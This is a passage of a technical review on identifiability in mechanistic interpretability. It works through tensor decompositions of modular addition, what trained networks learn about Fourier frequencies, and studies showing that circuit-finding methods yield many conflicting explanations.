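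Networks usually have real weights, however. For odd p, the terms for k and p − k are complex conjugates, and together they give (2/p)cos(α + β − γ), where α = 2πka/p, β = 2πkb/p and γ = 2πkc/p. This is a disguised form of multiplying two complex numbers, with one real and one imaginary part each. *On the tensor rank of multiplication in finite extensions of finite fields* (2019) reviews a classical result by which such a multiplication takes at least 2n − 1 products for polynomials modulo an irreducible polynomial of degree n. Complex numbers are the case n = 2, so they need three products. One way to use three is

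cos(α + β − γ) = (4/3) Σ_j cos(α + s + 2πj/3) cos(β + t + 2πj/3) cos(γ + s + t + 4πj/3),

with j = 0, 1, 2. Multiplying out the three cosines gives four kinds of term, and three of them cancel because their phases are evenly spaced. The identity holds for any numbers s and t, so there are infinitely many choices of three real terms.

A real decomposition of T therefore has one term for k = 0 and three for each of the (p − 1)/2 pairs. The total is (3p − 1)/2 terms, which is 34 for p = 23 and 169 for p = 113. No shorter real decomposition exists, because a lower bound of Alder and Strassen gives the same number. For T, their bound is 2p minus the number of frequencies, counting each pair once and including zero, so it equals 2p − (p + 1)/2 = (3p − 1)/2. *Bounds for Bilinear Complexity of Noncommutative Group Algebras* (2010) applies the bound to other groups.

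So T determines its frequencies and the plane spanned by each frequency's sine and cosine, but not the phases of individual real terms. The smallest real unit that can be considered unique is the block for a whole frequency, which has rank three and spans two dimensions in every mode.

### What networks learn from modular addition

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with 512 ReLU units on all pairs of numbers modulo 23. Each unit's input weights settled into a cosine of a single frequency with some phase φ, and its output weights into a cosine of the same frequency with phase 2φ. This matches the identity above when s = t = φ, as it must if both numbers pass through the same input weights. All 11 nonzero frequencies, which the tensor determines, appeared in every run, and within each frequency the phases were spread almost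 evenly around the circle.

Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) had earlier given weights of this kind for squared units. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern for another group, pairs of remainders modulo 3 and 5, with single-frequency units whose frequencies and phases are evenly distributed. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) trained squared units on numbers encoded as a mixture of three cosine waves, and the units again grouped by frequency while their phases spread out.

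It would be wrong to credit uniqueness with these tidy units. The networks have 512 units for a tensor that needs 34 real terms, so there is plenty of room to mix frequencies. For example, let u be the linear form that a squared unit of frequency 1 computes from its inputs, and let v be a linear form of frequency 2. Since

u² = ½(u + v)² + ½(u − v)² − v²,

three units could replace the original one without changing the tensor, and two of them would mix the frequencies.

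The explanation lies in training. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem of Morwani et al. about networks with at least 4(p − 1) squared units, which is 88 for p = 23. If the weights maximise, relative to their size, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one, then every unit has a single frequency, its two input phases add up to its output phase, and every frequency occurs in the network. He et al. point out that this theorem uses a non-standard measure of the weights' size, and they analyse gradient descent directly. They prove that the frequencies compete within each unit, and that the one with the largest initial magnitude and the best-aligned phases wins. The random initialisation therefore determines which unit gets which frequency.

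For squared units with evenly spread phases, the tensor of the trained layer is a multiple of T without its constant mode. This tensor's unique complex decomposition has 22 terms for p = 23, far fewer than the 512 units, so here the decomposition is a better summary than the list of neurons. The network's answers still differ from T because the network receives x and y as a sum of two indicator vectors, so it computes 2x and 2y as well as x + y. The right answer, x + y, gets only twice the score of either 2x or 2y. He et al. call this a flawed indicator function.

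The Fourier modes are meaningful because they explain how the network adds. They turn addition into multiplication, since ω^(ka) times ω^(kb) is ω^(k(a+b)). This identity gives the factors meaning, as the physics of light does for chemists. Shuffling the names of the 23 numbers would leave the factors just as unique, but a plot of their entries would no longer look like a wave, and a reader would have to work out the right order before recognising the arithmetic.

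Even here there is more than one reasonable unit of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that one can relabel the inputs so that units of different frequencies all have frequency 1. Viewed this way, the 11 frequencies are 11 copies of one algorithm. The CP decomposition separates these copies without showing that they implement the same algorithm.

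### Are mechanistic explanations identifiable?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own standards single out one explanation of a network's behaviour. They used networks small enough to list every candidate, including one that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two strategies:

1. Find a circuit, meaning a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret its units as logic gates. In the XOR network, 85 circuits worked perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. That makes 45,543 explanations.
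2. Start from a candidate algorithm and look for parts of the network's activations that play the role of its variables. This search found 159 minimal mappings that passed without error.

XOR is an extreme case because a function with four possible inputs puts few constraints on an explanation. The result doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorems, which apply only when two polynomials agree on all inputs and the explanations all have the same form, such as a sum of r rank-one terms.

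*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from the same laboratory in Grenoble, gives a framework that covers both situations. It defines an interpretability task by the questions an explanation has to answer, the class of allowed explanations and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the smallest error, apart from agreed symmetries. By this definition, Kruskal's theorem proves that one task is identifiable, while the table of angles compares four different tasks. The paper holds that whether a task is correct depends on its purpose, but that finding the best explanation for a fixed task is an objective problem.

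Realists might reply that a network implements one particular algorithm, but they would still need evidence that rules out the other candidates to identify it. Another possible reply is to choose the simplest explanation, but in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, even the minimal circuits include many that are incompatible with each other.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured the problem in GPT-2 small, using the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale ran published circuit-finding methods with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from existing implementations, and converted each circuit into a short standard statement of where the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Just under half of the combinations produced a circuit. Pairs of those combinations led to different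 statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement (41 percent) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next (28 percent) placed it in late layers.

Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential setting, still left 59 percent of circuit pairs in disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they were in, 27 percent disagreed. The circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated, which suggests that they are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Still, circuits of a given size agreed more often than random ones did, so they were not arbitrary. The study covers a single model and task. Choosing between CP terms, blocks and eigenvectors is a similar analytic decision, and there seems to be no comparable measurement of how much it changes the description of a trained polynomial network.

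### Does interpretability need uniqueness?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability needs identifiability, a view Usevich and colleagues share. A method can work on the data at hand for many reasons, and an identifiability result gives the assumption that must hold for it to work on other data. For instance, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them, and one can know this in advance. Though they strongly advocate identifiability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues add that it concerns what one can recover, and that whether a feature is meaningful is a separate empirical question.

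Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for identification assumptions in ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to them. The papers often relied instead on measures of success, such as the effect of deleting a component.

Uniqueness is most clearly needed for claims about what a component causes. Suppose a layer computes x₁² + x₂². Deleting the first term leaves x₂². But the same sum can be written as ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)², and deleting the first term then leaves ½(x₁ − x₂)². The result of a deletion experiment therefore depends on the chosen split as well as on the layer.

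According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues put usefulness first and would judge a method by its success on test tasks chosen to serve a larger goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail the goal. This reply is convincing for a safety monitor that has to work in new situations, but less so for a tool that people test under the conditions in which they use it.

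Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader already has and on what the reader wants to do with it. Neither of these affects whether a factor is unique.

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders prioritize sparsity, and modular addition shows a danger in this. For p = 23, a lookup table has 529 terms, one for each pair of numbers, with three nonzero weights each, or 1,587 in total. The 34 real Fourier terms have about 2,300 nonzero weights in total. Choosing the description with the fewest nonzero weights would therefore favor the lookup table and miss the arithmetic, although the Fourier description is the sparse one in Fourier coordinates.

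*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) suggests that a solution need not be unique, as long as all the solutions that are best by a given objective share the properties of interest. The real decompositions of T given above share their frequencies but differ in their phases, so statements about frequencies meet this requirement, but statements about the phase of a single unit do not.

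How much uniqueness one needs also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require knowing only the subspace that holds a concept, whereas editing a single fact requires knowing the individual directions. To remove one frequency from the modular addition network, one needs to know only the plane spanned by its sine and cosine, not how that plane is divided among the units.
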